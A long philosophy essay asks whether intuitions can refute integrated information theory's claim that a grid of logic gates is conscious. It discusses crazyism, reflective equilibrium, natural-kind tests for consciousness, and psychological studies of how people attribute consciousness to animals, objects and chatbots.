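Crazyism combines two theses. Universal Bizarreness is the thesis that every well-developed theory of how the mind relates to the world conflicts sharply with common sense. Universal Dubiety is the thesis that none of these theories compels belief. Schwitzgebel had already named both theses by 2014, and he defends them at greater length in *The Weirdness of the World*, where he replaces the word "crazy" with "wild".

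Schwitzgebel gives three arguments for the second thesis. First, leading experts disagree, and no expert has mastered all the evidence and arguments that the others rely on. He asks readers to imagine defending their favourite theory for six days in a room with Aristotle, Hume, Kant and the best living philosophers of mind. Readers who doubt they would win should also doubt that their case is compelling. Second, there is no agreed method for choosing between theories, because we have no instrument for detecting consciousness and considerations such as simplicity do not clearly favour one theory. Third, physicists do not yet understand the basic structure of the universe, so we can't be sure how minds fit into it.

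Schwitzgebel concludes that none of the four broad kinds of theory deserves much more than 50% confidence, and that more specific versions deserve less. IIT is far more specific than any of the four, so by this standard 60% confidence in it would be too high, and could not justify concluding that a grid is probably conscious.

In July 2025 Schwitzgebel added an argument that bears directly on Tononi's method. He asks us to suppose that scientists find a feature X that always accompanies consciousness in humans. Humans also have a metabolism, an evolutionary history and many other features, so the scientists would have learned only that X accompanies consciousness in beings with those other features, not that X is enough on its own. If X is integrated information, its link to consciousness in humans would not settle whether a grid without a metabolism has any experience.

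### Does a strange history imply a strange truth?

The historical record is weaker evidence for Universal Bizarreness than it first appears. Theories of mind contradict one another, so most of those on Schwitzgebel's list must be false. A defender of common sense could say that they are false because they departed from it, and that we can infer nothing about the true theory from their failure. The history supports Universal Bizarreness only if something would force the true theory to be bizarre as well. The claim that common sense is incoherent matters so much because, if it is true, any coherent theory must conflict with common sense somewhere.

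That claim requires most people to confidently reject every option, but they may have no settled view about whether snails have souls or whether physics leaves room for decisions. Sytsma argues in *There is no common sense about consciousness* that people without training in analytic philosophy do not find inner mental qualities obvious, though dualists and panpsychists often assume everyone does, so some of what philosophers call common sense about the mind may be their own opinion.

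The essay *Philosophers' folly* argues that the problem lies in philosophical method. On this account, common sense includes both beliefs and a way of using them, and people apply each belief only in certain contexts. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa did not notice contradictions in their beliefs about witchcraft because the contradictions never came up in the situations where they used those beliefs. A philosopher finds a contradiction only by taking beliefs from different contexts and drawing long chains of inferences from them.

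This may well describe how people think, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a general theory of consciousness. A rule that covers every physical system has to apply in every context, so it can't preserve beliefs that hold only in some. The essay suggests that certain facts may hold only relative to a context. That is hard to accept for consciousness, since a rabbit's pain does not seem to depend on the context in which we discuss it.

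Universal Bizarreness could also be true even if common sense is coherent. Suppose common sense has confident opinions on 20 independent questions about consciousness, and each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The true theory would then probably be bizarre on at least one question, even though common sense was reliable on each.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the thesis protects IIT much less than one might expect. A person can accept that common sense is wrong about something and still be 95% confident that the grid is unconscious. To weaken that judgement, a defender of IIT needs a reason to think that common sense fails on questions like this one. Schwitzgebel gives part of such a reason by arguing that we are least reliable about cases far from daily life, and the grid is such a case.

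### Are all bizarre theories equally bizarre?

Schwitzgebel calls a theory bizarre if most people confidently reject at least one of its consequences. It doesn't matter how many they reject or how absurd those consequences seem. He acknowledges that some crazy views are crazier than others, so showing that every theory is bizarre does not show that all are equally bizarre.

Aaronson can therefore accept Universal Bizarreness and still reject IIT. He already expects a good theory to surprise us about unclear cases. He objects that IIT is wrong about cases he considers clear, and that there is no limit to how large its error can be. A theory that attributed a trace of experience to a worm might also be bizarre by Schwitzgebel's definition, but it would not have this fault.

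We attribute consciousness to animals partly because they pursue goals and respond flexibly to their surroundings. The United States does this too, so someone who concludes that it is conscious is applying reasons we already use for animals. Those reasons do not apply to the grid, so accepting that it is conscious means trusting IIT's own criterion over those reasons.

If every theory is bizarre, though, critics can't reject IIT just because it has a bizarre consequence, since the same argument would refute every theory, including the true one. They have to show that IIT's consequences are worse than those of its rivals, or that it has less evidence to make up for them.

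Schwitzgebel allows such comparisons. He says that we should not abandon common sense, because we have no clearly better tool, and that theories deserve different degrees of confidence. For example, a theory on which people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday, deserves almost none. In his 2026 book he adds that uncertain theories can still guide judgements about particular systems. A system with all the features that the leading theories favour is more likely to be conscious than a system with none of them. By this standard, a rabbit is a better candidate than the grid, which has many causal loops but no senses, goals or representation of itself.

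Schwitzgebel's view therefore gives Tononi only limited help. It removes the quickest argument against a conscious grid, but Schwitzgebel also denies that any theory has enough support to compel us to accept that the grid is conscious. We must then weigh common sense against scientific evidence and theoretical elegance. Schwitzgebel says we have to do our "unconfident best" with these tools and offers no rule for how much each should count.

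## Revising judgements and theories together in reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers often have to choose between an attractive principle and a firm judgement about a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, their dominant method is to adjust principles and judgements to each other until they agree. Someone who applies this method to consciousness can start with IIT and the judgement that the grid feels nothing, and may end up rejecting either one.

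### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment when he asked what justifies the rules of deductive logic. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he answered that rules and inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

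For example, someone might propose that whatever is true of every part of a thing is true of the whole. Every brick in a house weighs less than ten kilograms, so by this rule the house does too, and we reject the rule. Sometimes we keep the rule and reject the inference instead. People who know that rain makes the street wet may infer from a wet street that it has rained. They withdraw the inference when someone mentions a burst pipe, because they accept that true premises should guarantee a true conclusion. Goodman admitted that this way of justifying rules is circular but called the circle "a virtuous one".

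John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He pointed out that we are confident that racial discrimination is unjust but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth. A theory of justice should fit our firmest convictions and guide us where we are in doubt. Aaronson similarly wants a theory of consciousness to be right about people and rocks before we consult it about fetuses. But Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", which we may revise if they conflict with a good enough theory. He also warned that a new case can upset an equilibrium.

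### Which judgements to include

Rawls started only from considered judgements, which people make when they are able to judge well, are in a suitable situation and want to get the answer right. They should know the relevant facts, for instance, and should not be frightened or stand to gain from a particular answer. Rawls also left out judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that we may well give those up later, but have no reason to dismiss them at the start.

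The judgement about the grid meets most of these conditions. A reader with no stake in IIT can learn how the gates work and think about them calmly. It is less clear that anyone can judge such a case well. We judge every day whether people and animals are asleep or in pain, and what they do next sometimes shows that we were wrong, but nobody has had this kind of practice with logic gates.

Considered judgements can also be general, such as Tononi's axiom that every experience is unified, and these have to be weighed against judgements about cases. T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, says that it rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance, or excluding any class of considered judgements. Anyone who adopts the method must therefore allow that Tononi's axioms and Aaronson's paradigm cases could turn out to be wrong.

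### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgements, with only minor changes to those judgements. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar that describes a speaker's command of a language. A narrow equilibrium about consciousness would likewise describe how we attribute consciousness, and we might be attributing it wrongly. Chalmers had the same worry about requiring a theory to agree with common sense.

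Reflective equilibrium is also too easy to reach. Suppose we add to IIT the condition that a conscious system must be made of nerve cells. The new theory no longer implies that the grid is conscious, and it may fit our other judgements equally well. But we have no reason to believe it unless we can explain why nerve cells matter.

To reach a wide equilibrium, a person must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other subjects. For consciousness, the background theories would include theories of how brains work and of why people attribute minds to things. The person may change any of their judgements in the process, even radically.

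The philosopher Norman Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. A defender of IIT might argue that the grid intuition is unreliable because people judge circuits badly. If the only evidence for this is that people disagree with IIT, the argument adds nothing. A critic who argues that consciousness requires intelligent behaviour has the same problem if the only evidence is that grids and walls seem unconscious.

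### Judgements, principles and conflicts

To apply the method to consciousness, we first list some judgements and how confident we are in each. In a report published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the author did something similar, rating mammals, birds and fishes as more likely than not to be conscious and insects as unlikely to be. The author called these probabilities very "made-up", and the figures below are also invented.

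| Judgement | Starting confidence |
|---|---|
| I am conscious now | Certain |
| Other waking adults are conscious | 99.9% |
| Dogs are conscious | 98% |
| People who lose their cerebellum remain conscious | 98% |
| Fish are conscious | 75% |
| Rocks are not conscious | 98% |
| The grid is not conscious | 95% |
| Block's nation of China has no experience of its own | 80% |

Changing one of these judgements may affect others. Someone who decides that logic gates can have experiences, for example, may become less sure that rocks cannot. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, argue that the intuitions that conflict with panpsychism form a structured pattern, which they name after the "Great Chain of Being".

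Next we need candidate principles. One is IIT, and another is the functional principle that a system is conscious if and only if it uses information as waking people do, to direct attention, remember events and control behaviour. Suppose both seem to fit the first six judgements reasonably well, and we start by giving each a 40% chance of being true.

Each principle conflicts with one of the last two judgements. IIT implies that the grid is conscious, so it can't be more probable than that verdict, to which we gave only 5%. The functional principle implies that Block's nation is conscious, because the nation does everything a brain does, but we gave that verdict only 20%. In each conflict we must lower our confidence in the principle, raise our confidence in the strange verdict, or do some of both. Another encyclopedia entry called *Reflective Equilibrium* says to decide case by case, according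 to what seems most likely to be true on reflection.

### Two people who start from the same list

Suppose that Ann and Ben both start with these figures but differ in some of their other beliefs.

Ann believes that consciousness depends on what a system does with information. Her evidence is that people can usually report, remember and act on what they consciously perceive. She also thinks this functional principle explains the facts about the cerebellum as well as IIT does. She therefore sees little reason to give up her judgement about the grid, and rejects IIT.

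Her reasons for the functional principle also apply to Block's nation, so she drops her intuition that the nation has no experience. She thinks she can treat the grid differently because, unlike the nation, it doesn't do the things that led her to attribute consciousness to people.

Ben believes that what a system does can't settle whether it has experiences. He is very confident that Block's nation feels nothing, so he rejects the functional principle. He also accepts Tononi's axioms and the step from them to the postulates, which makes IIT the best theory he knows.

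Ben appeals to psychology to explain why the grid still seems unconscious to him. In *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, Adleberg argues that we are very unlikely to see a system as conscious if someone describes it to us as a mechanism. Ben concludes that the grid would seem unconscious to him whether or not it was conscious, so he drops his intuition.

| Claim | Both at the start | Ann at the end | Ben at the end |
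|---|---|---|---|
| IIT is true | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| The functional principle is true | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| The grid is conscious | 5% | 4% | 65% |
| Block's nation is conscious | 20% | 65% | 10% |

Ann and Ben started with the same confidence that the grid is unconscious and knew the same facts about the brain. They reached opposite conclusions mainly because they disagreed about whether consciousness depends on what a system does. Neither of them got their view on that question from thinking about the grid.

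If Adleberg's argument undermines Ben's intuition about the grid, it seems to undermine his intuition about Block's nation too, since the nation is also a mechanism, made of people passing signals to one another. Ben's intuition about the nation was his reason for rejecting the functional principle, so he needs a separate argument against that principle before his beliefs are in equilibrium. Ann is more consistent here, but she has to assume that what accompanies consciousness in humans is necessary for it everywhere.

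### Consciousness as a natural kind

Some researchers use a similar method to develop tests for consciousness. They treat consciousness as a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share an underlying nature, as all samples of gold do. Bayne and Shea (2020), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, illustrate the approach with the history of hepatitis. Doctors used to diagnose hepatitis from signs such as fever and yellow skin. Investigators noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission. They eventually traced these patterns to different viruses. Doctors now test for the viruses, and they can rely on a test result even when it conflicts with the signs that started the search.

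The signs of consciousness include verbal reports, deliberate control of behaviour and memory of events. If these tend to appear and disappear together, researchers can look for whatever explains the pattern and then test for that directly.

Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, propose an order for doing this. Researchers should begin with healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and see which tests agree. In one test, they ask a person to imagine playing tennis and look for the brain activity this normally produces. In another, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is.

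Researchers can then try these tests on the groups most like healthy adults, such as infants or unresponsive patients, and add new tests suited to each group. If a patient imagines tennis on request but shows no sign of following a story, one of the tests may have given the wrong answer. Researchers have to judge which one by how reliable each test has been in similar groups. What they learn can also change how much they trust a test in healthy adults. They would then move on to less familiar systems.

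Brown, Paul and Birch ask in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* where this process should start once researchers go beyond healthy adults. Bayne, Seth and their colleagues reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024) that they are not sure how much the two groups really disagree.

Like reflective equilibrium, this approach starts from ordinary judgements and allows later findings to correct them. It has the advantage that researchers' beliefs don't determine whether two tests agree. Ann could make her beliefs coherent by changing her mind about Block's nation, but that would not make a patient pass a test.

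### How far the method reaches

This method is hard to extend to the grid. When researchers move from adults to infants, other mammals and insects, they always have a nervous system and some behaviour to study. The grid has neither, it can't imagine tennis or follow a story, and no series of similar systems connects it to a person.

Bayne and Shea suggest that we could also assess unfamiliar cases by finding out why the signs of consciousness occur together. We ordinarily encounter nitrogen as a gas, but once chemists understood what it is, they could see that it would be a liquid under other conditions. If researchers found that a certain kind of information processing explains the signs of consciousness, they could check whether a machine has it. If the explanation involved something found only in living things, it would be much harder to say whether a machine could be conscious. The grid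 might also have a kind of consciousness with a different basis from ours, which tests developed on humans could miss.

In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik would extend conclusions to systems very different from known conscious ones only by careful analogy. Both kinds of system must share a structure that either helps explain consciousness or is explained by it. Negro and Mudrik compare this to the discovery of sound waves, which relied on a similarity to water waves. Tononi's comparison of the grid with grid-like areas of the cortex has this form, though those areas may explain only why our experience seems spatial.

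Negro and Mudrik also discuss an argument like the one from the grid. One test for consciousness is whether an animal can weigh a reward against something harmful. The worm *C. elegans* passes, and Liz Irvine concluded that the test is invalid because the worm is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik worry that reasoning this way defeats the purpose of having tests. They suggest that intuitions can help validate tests in clear cases, such as healthy adults or shoes, but should count for almost nothing where there is no consensus.

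Aaronson would presumably class the grid, like shoes, as clearly not conscious, while Tononi denies that there is a consensus about it. So we can't use the proposal to decide how to treat the grid intuition until we have decided how clear a case the grid is. Progress may be difficult even with familiar systems. Mckilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that our limited access to consciousness poses serious challenges both for testing theories and for refining measurements step by step.

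### Coherence and truth

A set of beliefs can be coherent and still false. McKenty's imaginary person, who has only ever felt heat in a kettle, has coherent beliefs about heat but is wrong about frying pans. Richard Brandt made a related objection to Rawls, saying nobody had shown that a person's initial confidence in a moral judgement makes it credible.

Defenders reply that people who have considered the rival principles and arguments usually have better-supported views than people who have not. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the better-supported views are likely to be true. The person with the kettle could find the mistake by touching a hot frying pan, but we have no comparable way to check our judgement about the grid.

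Another problem is that careful people can reach different equilibria, as Ann and Ben do. Scanlon recommends looking for the point where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If we can't fault either of them, he says, we may have to accept that both views are equally justified. But Ann and Ben can't both be right about the grid, so if neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, each should probably become less confident.

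The philosopher Ian Phillips raised a similar objection to the natural-kind method, arguing that researchers who start with different signs of consciousness may find different patterns. Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers already agree on many of the signs, and that if consciousness is a natural kind, their answers should converge as they add more signs. They admit that this might not happen, just as researchers studying hepatitis could have started with different patients and found different viruses.

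### Tidying up prejudice

Another worry is that the method only organises our prejudices. Peter Singer argues that many moral intuitions are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. People using wide equilibrium can take such findings into account and revise the affected judgements, as Ben did with Adleberg's argument.

Singer complains that a method which can absorb every criticism is nearly empty. Scanlon partly agrees, but points out that the method still rules out giving any judgements special protection. This matters in the dispute over the grid because both sides have treated some of their claims as beyond revision. However, Ben cannot use the method to work out how much weight to give Adleberg's argument, which he would need to know before deciding about the grid.

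### Ethics and facts about experience

Reflective equilibrium may suit ethics better than consciousness. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology" and said it did not presuppose objective moral truths. Some philosophers think moral truths depend on what we would accept after reflection. This is much harder to believe about experience, since whether the grid feels anything does not depend on what we conclude.

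The method could still be useful for consciousness, since some of its defenders also believe in objective moral truths and treat an equilibrium as evidence of them. But evidence has to be connected to what it is about. Our judgements about other people plausibly have such a connection, because we have the same kind of brain and can compare our reports. It is much less clear what would connect our judgements about logic gates to whether they have experiences, and coherence among our beliefs does not supply this connection.

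### Do philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all?

Most of this debate assumes that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, but Herman Cappelen denies this. In *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, Herok (2023) defends the more limited claim that ethicists do not argue that something is true because it seems true. Ethicists often start from intuitive claims, but Herok considers their intuitiveness incidental.

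Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, and many people's first impulse is to refuse to plug in. Herok accepts that this impulse is evidence about what motivates people, but denies that Nozick used it as evidence that we should not plug in.

If critics of IIT argue in the same way, their premise is that the grid is not conscious, rather than that it seems not to be. They then need reasons for this premise, such as that the grid does none of the things that lead us to attribute consciousness to animals. Showing that people have poor intuitions about circuits would not by itself answer those reasons.

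Herok says that most of his argument applies to philosophy in general, but a strong case outside ethics would need more work. Aaronson may be a counterexample, since his view of paradigm cases seems to make the intuition itself count against a theory.

Reflective equilibrium can accommodate either view, because considered judgements don't have to be intuitions. A person may have inferred them from other beliefs. But if the fact that the grid seems unconscious is no evidence that it is unconscious, Ann and Ben need another reason to start with 95% confidence.

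## Are intuitions about what is conscious reliable?

Ben stopped trusting his intuition about the grid when he found a psychological explanation for it. His reasoning is a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief lacks support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Applied to the grid, the argument has four steps:

1. A thing seems conscious to us when it shows certain cues, such as a face, movement, goal-directed behaviour or a likeness to us. Without them, it seems unconscious.
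2. The grid would show none of these cues even if it were conscious.
3. So the grid would seem unconscious to us whether or not it was.
4. So our intuition that the grid is unconscious is no evidence that it is.

A smoke alarm does not react to carbon monoxide, so its silence is no evidence about whether the gas is present. If the argument works, our intuition is likewise no evidence about whether the grid is conscious.

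A critic of IIT can object that goal-directed behaviour is more than a cue. If consciousness consists in using information to pursue goals, the grid's lack of goals is an excellent reason to think it unconscious. The debunker can accept this, because a theory of consciousness would then support the judgement, and the bare impression that gates feel nothing would add no further support.

### What makes a thing seem conscious

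The first step is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Adam Arico and colleagues proposed in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011) that a few simple features, such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, automatically incline us to attribute conscious states to a thing. They gave people two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of a thing with a property, such as an insect with feeling pain. Adleberg reports that participants attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70% of trials, to plants in 10%, and to vehicles and moving natural objects in 6% each.

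Participants took longer to deny these states to insects than to vehicles. Arico and colleagues took this as a sign that participants first had to overcome an inclination to say yes. However, in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) report that people were also slow to deny these states to plants, which have no eyes and rarely move visibly. Perhaps being alive is a cue too, or perhaps a slow answer doesn't always reveal an inclination to say yes. These were also snap judgements, whereas someone who rejects IIT because of the grid has usually thought about it for longer.

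Movement alone can make people describe a thing as if it had a mind. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. In Adleberg's account, 33 of the 34 people who wrote down what happened described the shapes as agents. The other person used geometric terms, but called one triangle "he". Presumably none of them believed triangles have minds, so people can have this inclination and overrule it.

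In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used 2,399 online surveys to study how people compare different minds. People compared 13 characters two at a time, judging, for instance, whether a five-year-old girl is more or less likely than a chimpanzee to be able to feel pain. The other characters included a fetus, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

The ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, which Gray and colleagues called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, pain, joy and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation. Agency included planning, memory and self-control, and accounted for 8%. People thought that God had a great deal of Agency but little Experience, so they don't simply attribute feelings to whatever seems intelligent. This is compatible with Arico's proposal, because a frog has eyes and reacts to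 things even if it can't plan. But the survey only ranked the characters against one another, so the results don't show whether people think the lowest ones have any experience at all. The survey also didn't include things like rocks or circuits.

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people thought it natural to say that a corporation intends something, but odd to say that it feels joy. They suggested that people attribute experience partly based on what a thing is made of, not only on how it works. Arico later found that sentences about a corporation's feelings sounded better with some context, such as what it was upset about. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols then argued that people who talk about a corporation's mental states usually mean those of its members. If so, how people judge these sentences is weak evidence of whether they think a group could have a mind of its own,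 and even weaker evidence of whether they think a grid could, since a grid has no members.

### Describing a system as a mechanism

Ben relied on Adleberg's argument that we are unlikely to see a system as conscious when someone describes it as a mechanism, which is how philosophers present the grid. But the description has no bearing on whether the system is conscious. Adleberg compares its influence to that of a bad smell, which made people in one experiment judge wrongdoing more harshly.

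Some of the evidence for this influence is indirect, because it comes from studies that did not test judgments about what is conscious. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that people attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters whose behaviour was described in terms of neuroscience. In a brain-imaging study, Anthony Jack and colleagues found that thinking about other people's minds reduced activity in regions used for mechanical puzzles, and that working on those puzzles reduced activity in regions used for thinking about minds.

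In Björnsson and Shepherd's first study, 151 people each read one of four descriptions of a machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Two of the descriptions differed only in whether the machine was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that the machine probably had a conscious mental life. The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the non-deterministic one. In a second study, with 79 people, the averages were 2.71 and 3.98.

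Whether a brain is deterministic seems to have little to do with whether it has experiences, so this looks like the effect of an irrelevant factor. XOR gates are also deterministic, which may be partly why the grid seems lifeless. But the other two descriptions in the first study differed in whether scientists could predict and control the machine, and this made no significant difference (3.22 against 3.72). Predictability might also have been expected to make the machine seem more mechanical.

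Researchers have also varied how they describe language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) assigned 470 people to watch videos that presented these systems as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion videos changed which mental capacities people attributed to the systems. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that used either human or computational metaphors and found no effect. If mechanistic language reliably stopped people from attributing minds to language models, the computational stories should have lowered their ratings.

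### Chatbots that seem conscious

Chatbots show some of the cues that the grid lacks, such as answering questions, referring to themselves and sometimes describing feelings. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports on a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (certainly not conscious) to 100 (certainly conscious), and 67% gave it some possibility of being conscious. A rating of 2 was enough to count towards the 67%, so the headline overstates the result by implying that most users believe ChatGPT is conscious.

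*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a later survey in which 57% of 410 Americans chose a number above 1, but the median was only 6. On average, the same people gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for capacities such as reasoning and 12 for capacities such as fear and happiness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from May 2024, when the median estimate among 825 American adults was a 5% probability that any AI system had experiences. Most people, then, left the possibility open but thought it unlikely, though they were judging much weaker systems than today's.

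Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious the chatbot Claude 3 Opus seemed in each of 99 passages from its conversations. They analysed each person's ratings separately and found a statistically significant pattern for 82 people. Self-reflection significantly affected the ratings of 39 of these people, and emotional language did so for 35, mostly raising the ratings. Displays of knowledge significantly affected the ratings of 39, mostly lowering them.

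All the passages came from one system, so the ratings changed with its words even though the system stayed the same. A program trained on human writing can produce sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any. *AI models as consciousness attributors* notes more generally that the cues people respond to need not be the properties that would produce experience according to a given theory. If Tononi is right, our intuitions can fail in both directions, because a chatbot on an ordinary computer can seem somewhat conscious without having experiences like ours, while a grid seems lifeless but is conscious. The surveys can't confirm this, since we would need to know which systems are conscious to count anyone's answers as mistakes.

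It is also unclear how many respondents mean what they say. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) lists ten attitudes someone might express by calling a chatbot conscious, including pretence, conformity, loyalty to an online community and sincere belief. A person might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

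### Rocks, chairs and the universe

Arico's study included artefacts and inanimate natural objects, but the comparison Adleberg describes leaves them out. In *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, Nayak and Griffiths (2022) surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. They asked what these people had believed about the consciousness of things like rocks and chairs before and after the experience.

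| Can it have conscious experience? | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Myself | 80% | 97% |
| Other people | 78% | 94% |
| Some four-legged animals | 59% | 79% |
| Some insects | 33% | 57% |
| Plants | 26% | 61% |
| Natural objects such as rocks | 8% | 26% |
| Man-made objects such as chairs | 3% | 15% |
| The universe (is it conscious?) | 34% | 80% |

Respondents did not become more superstitious about black cats or broken mirrors, so they had not simply become more credulous. A drug presumably gives people no new information about rocks, so if it can change whether they think rocks are conscious, something other than the facts about rocks influences that judgement.

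The survey is weak evidence, though. Nayak and Griffiths recruited people because their beliefs had changed, had no comparison group, and relied on memories of experiences from an average of eight years earlier. In the top row, one in five respondents did not recall agreeing that they themselves could have conscious experience, which suggests that many of them misremembered or understood the question differently.

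### Disagreement and error

People differ in what seems conscious to them. Kang and colleagues sorted their participants into seven groups according to which features of a passage influenced their ratings of consciousness. Fluent language raised the ratings in one group and lowered them in another.

When people give opposite answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. But disagreement alone doesn't show that everyone is unreliable. A colour-blind driver and a driver with normal vision may disagree about a traffic light, but that is no reason to distrust normal vision.

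Agreement doesn't prove that intuitions are reliable either. Nearly everyone who looks at the Müller-Lyer illusion sees two equal lines as unequal. Barcellos (2025) notes in *The Limits of Common Sense* that early studies suggested philosophical intuitions vary greatly between cultures, but larger, later studies found them more stable in many areas. This weakens the objection that intuitions depend on who has them, but it does not affect the debunking argument. If everyone relies on the same cues, the grid will seem unconscious to everyone, whether or not it is. So even if a survey confirmed Tononi's report that many people find a conscious grid intuitive, the result would not help either side much.

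### Do experts judge better?

Most of these studies tested ordinary people, but the dispute over the grid is mainly between specialists. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers are experts at thought experiments, as scientists are at laboratory experiments. If he is right, what misleads the public might not mislead philosophers.

Philosophers do answer some questions differently from other people. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a 2010 study in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave the same questions to philosophers and non-philosophers. Both groups agreed that humans see red and feel pain. Most philosophers denied that a robot could do either. Non-philosophers tended to deny that the robot felt pain, but generally agreed that it saw red.

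Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept of experience, which covers seeing red as well as feeling pain. Critics reply that the non-philosophers may have taken "seeing red" to mean only detecting it. In a follow-up that Björnsson and Shepherd describe, fewer people said that a robot "saw" green than that it "detected" green. Sytsma objected to the design. When he revised it, about half of the participants agreed that the robot saw the object.

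This affects how we interpret ordinary opinions about the grid. Tononi thinks the grid experiences empty space, which is more like seeing than feeling pain. Someone who says the grid isn't conscious may only mean it can't suffer or enjoy anything, and Tononi need not deny that. Philosophers are less likely to misunderstand the question, but they may not be better at answering it.

Reflection could also improve people's judgements, but Díaz found no sign that it changes them. In his first study, 58 people read about a brain region that is active whenever someone feels pain, and 79% agreed that pain is just this activity. In the second, 77% of 64 people agreed. Agreement was lower, at 57%, among a further 60 people whom Díaz told that the matter was controversial.

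In the last study, 119 people took a short test of whether they could resist a tempting wrong answer. One question was what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place (second, not first). People who did well were not significantly more or less likely to think that pain is something more than brain activity. But doing well on four puzzles is a poor proxy for having spent years on philosophy, and Díaz asked people what pain is rather than which things can feel it.

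Technical knowledge doesn't produce agreement either. Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the probability that any AI system had experiences in 2024 was 1%, compared with 5% for the public. The two groups' longer-term forecasts did not differ significantly. Kang and colleagues found that people who knew more about language models were more inclined to think that Claude might be conscious (a correlation of 0.34). This may be because familiarity reveals something relevant to them or because it makes them easier to impress.

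Adleberg adds that philosophers are often committed to a theory, which may bias their judgement. The more basic problem is that experts usually become reliable by finding out when they were wrong, as doctors do with a mistaken diagnosis, and nobody can find out whether they were wrong about logic gates being conscious. Reflection can still help by exposing confusions, such as the assumption that a conscious grid would have to think. It also lets people overrule their first impression of Heider and Simmel's triangles, though only by relying on what they already believe about triangles.

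### How far the argument reaches

In *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, Mizrahi argues that we should distrust thought experiments in general. He compares them to drawings of impossible objects, such as a triangle of solid beams that could not exist in three dimensions, and argues that both are equally bad conditions for judging. One explanation of why such drawings fool us is that we make assumptions that usually work, for instance that edges which seem to meet really do.

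Barcellos proposes a narrower restriction, based on the philosopher Rolla's idea that we can rely on a skill only in circumstances sufficiently like those in which we learned it. We learned to apply the concept of consciousness to people and animals in ordinary life, so Barcellos would keep our judgements about those cases and suspend judgement about remote ones. This would exclude the intuition about the grid. McKenty's kettle example supports the same caution.

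Rocks are harder to classify. They are familiar, but we have no practice in finding out whether they are conscious. Adleberg thinks it reasonable to give some weight to the strong intuition that they are not. However, the debunking argument against the grid intuition applies equally to rocks. A rock shows no cues of consciousness either, and would seem unconscious whether or not it was. Anyone who dismisses the grid intuition for this reason should dismiss the rock intuition too.

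We can still have other reasons for thinking rocks are unconscious. Nothing we know of inside a rock resembles the processes that accompany experience in people. A critic can say much the same about the grid, but with less confidence, because the grid's units influence their neighbours somewhat as neurons do in the grid-like areas of cortex that Tononi points to.

This argument leaves us with reasons to believe that other people are conscious. They show every cue, as would an unfeeling robot that looked and behaved like a person, but we don't rely on the cues alone. Other people also have brains like ours, and they describe dreams, pains and optical illusions that match our own, often without having heard us describe them first. This evidence is not conclusive, but it doesn't depend on the automatic impression.

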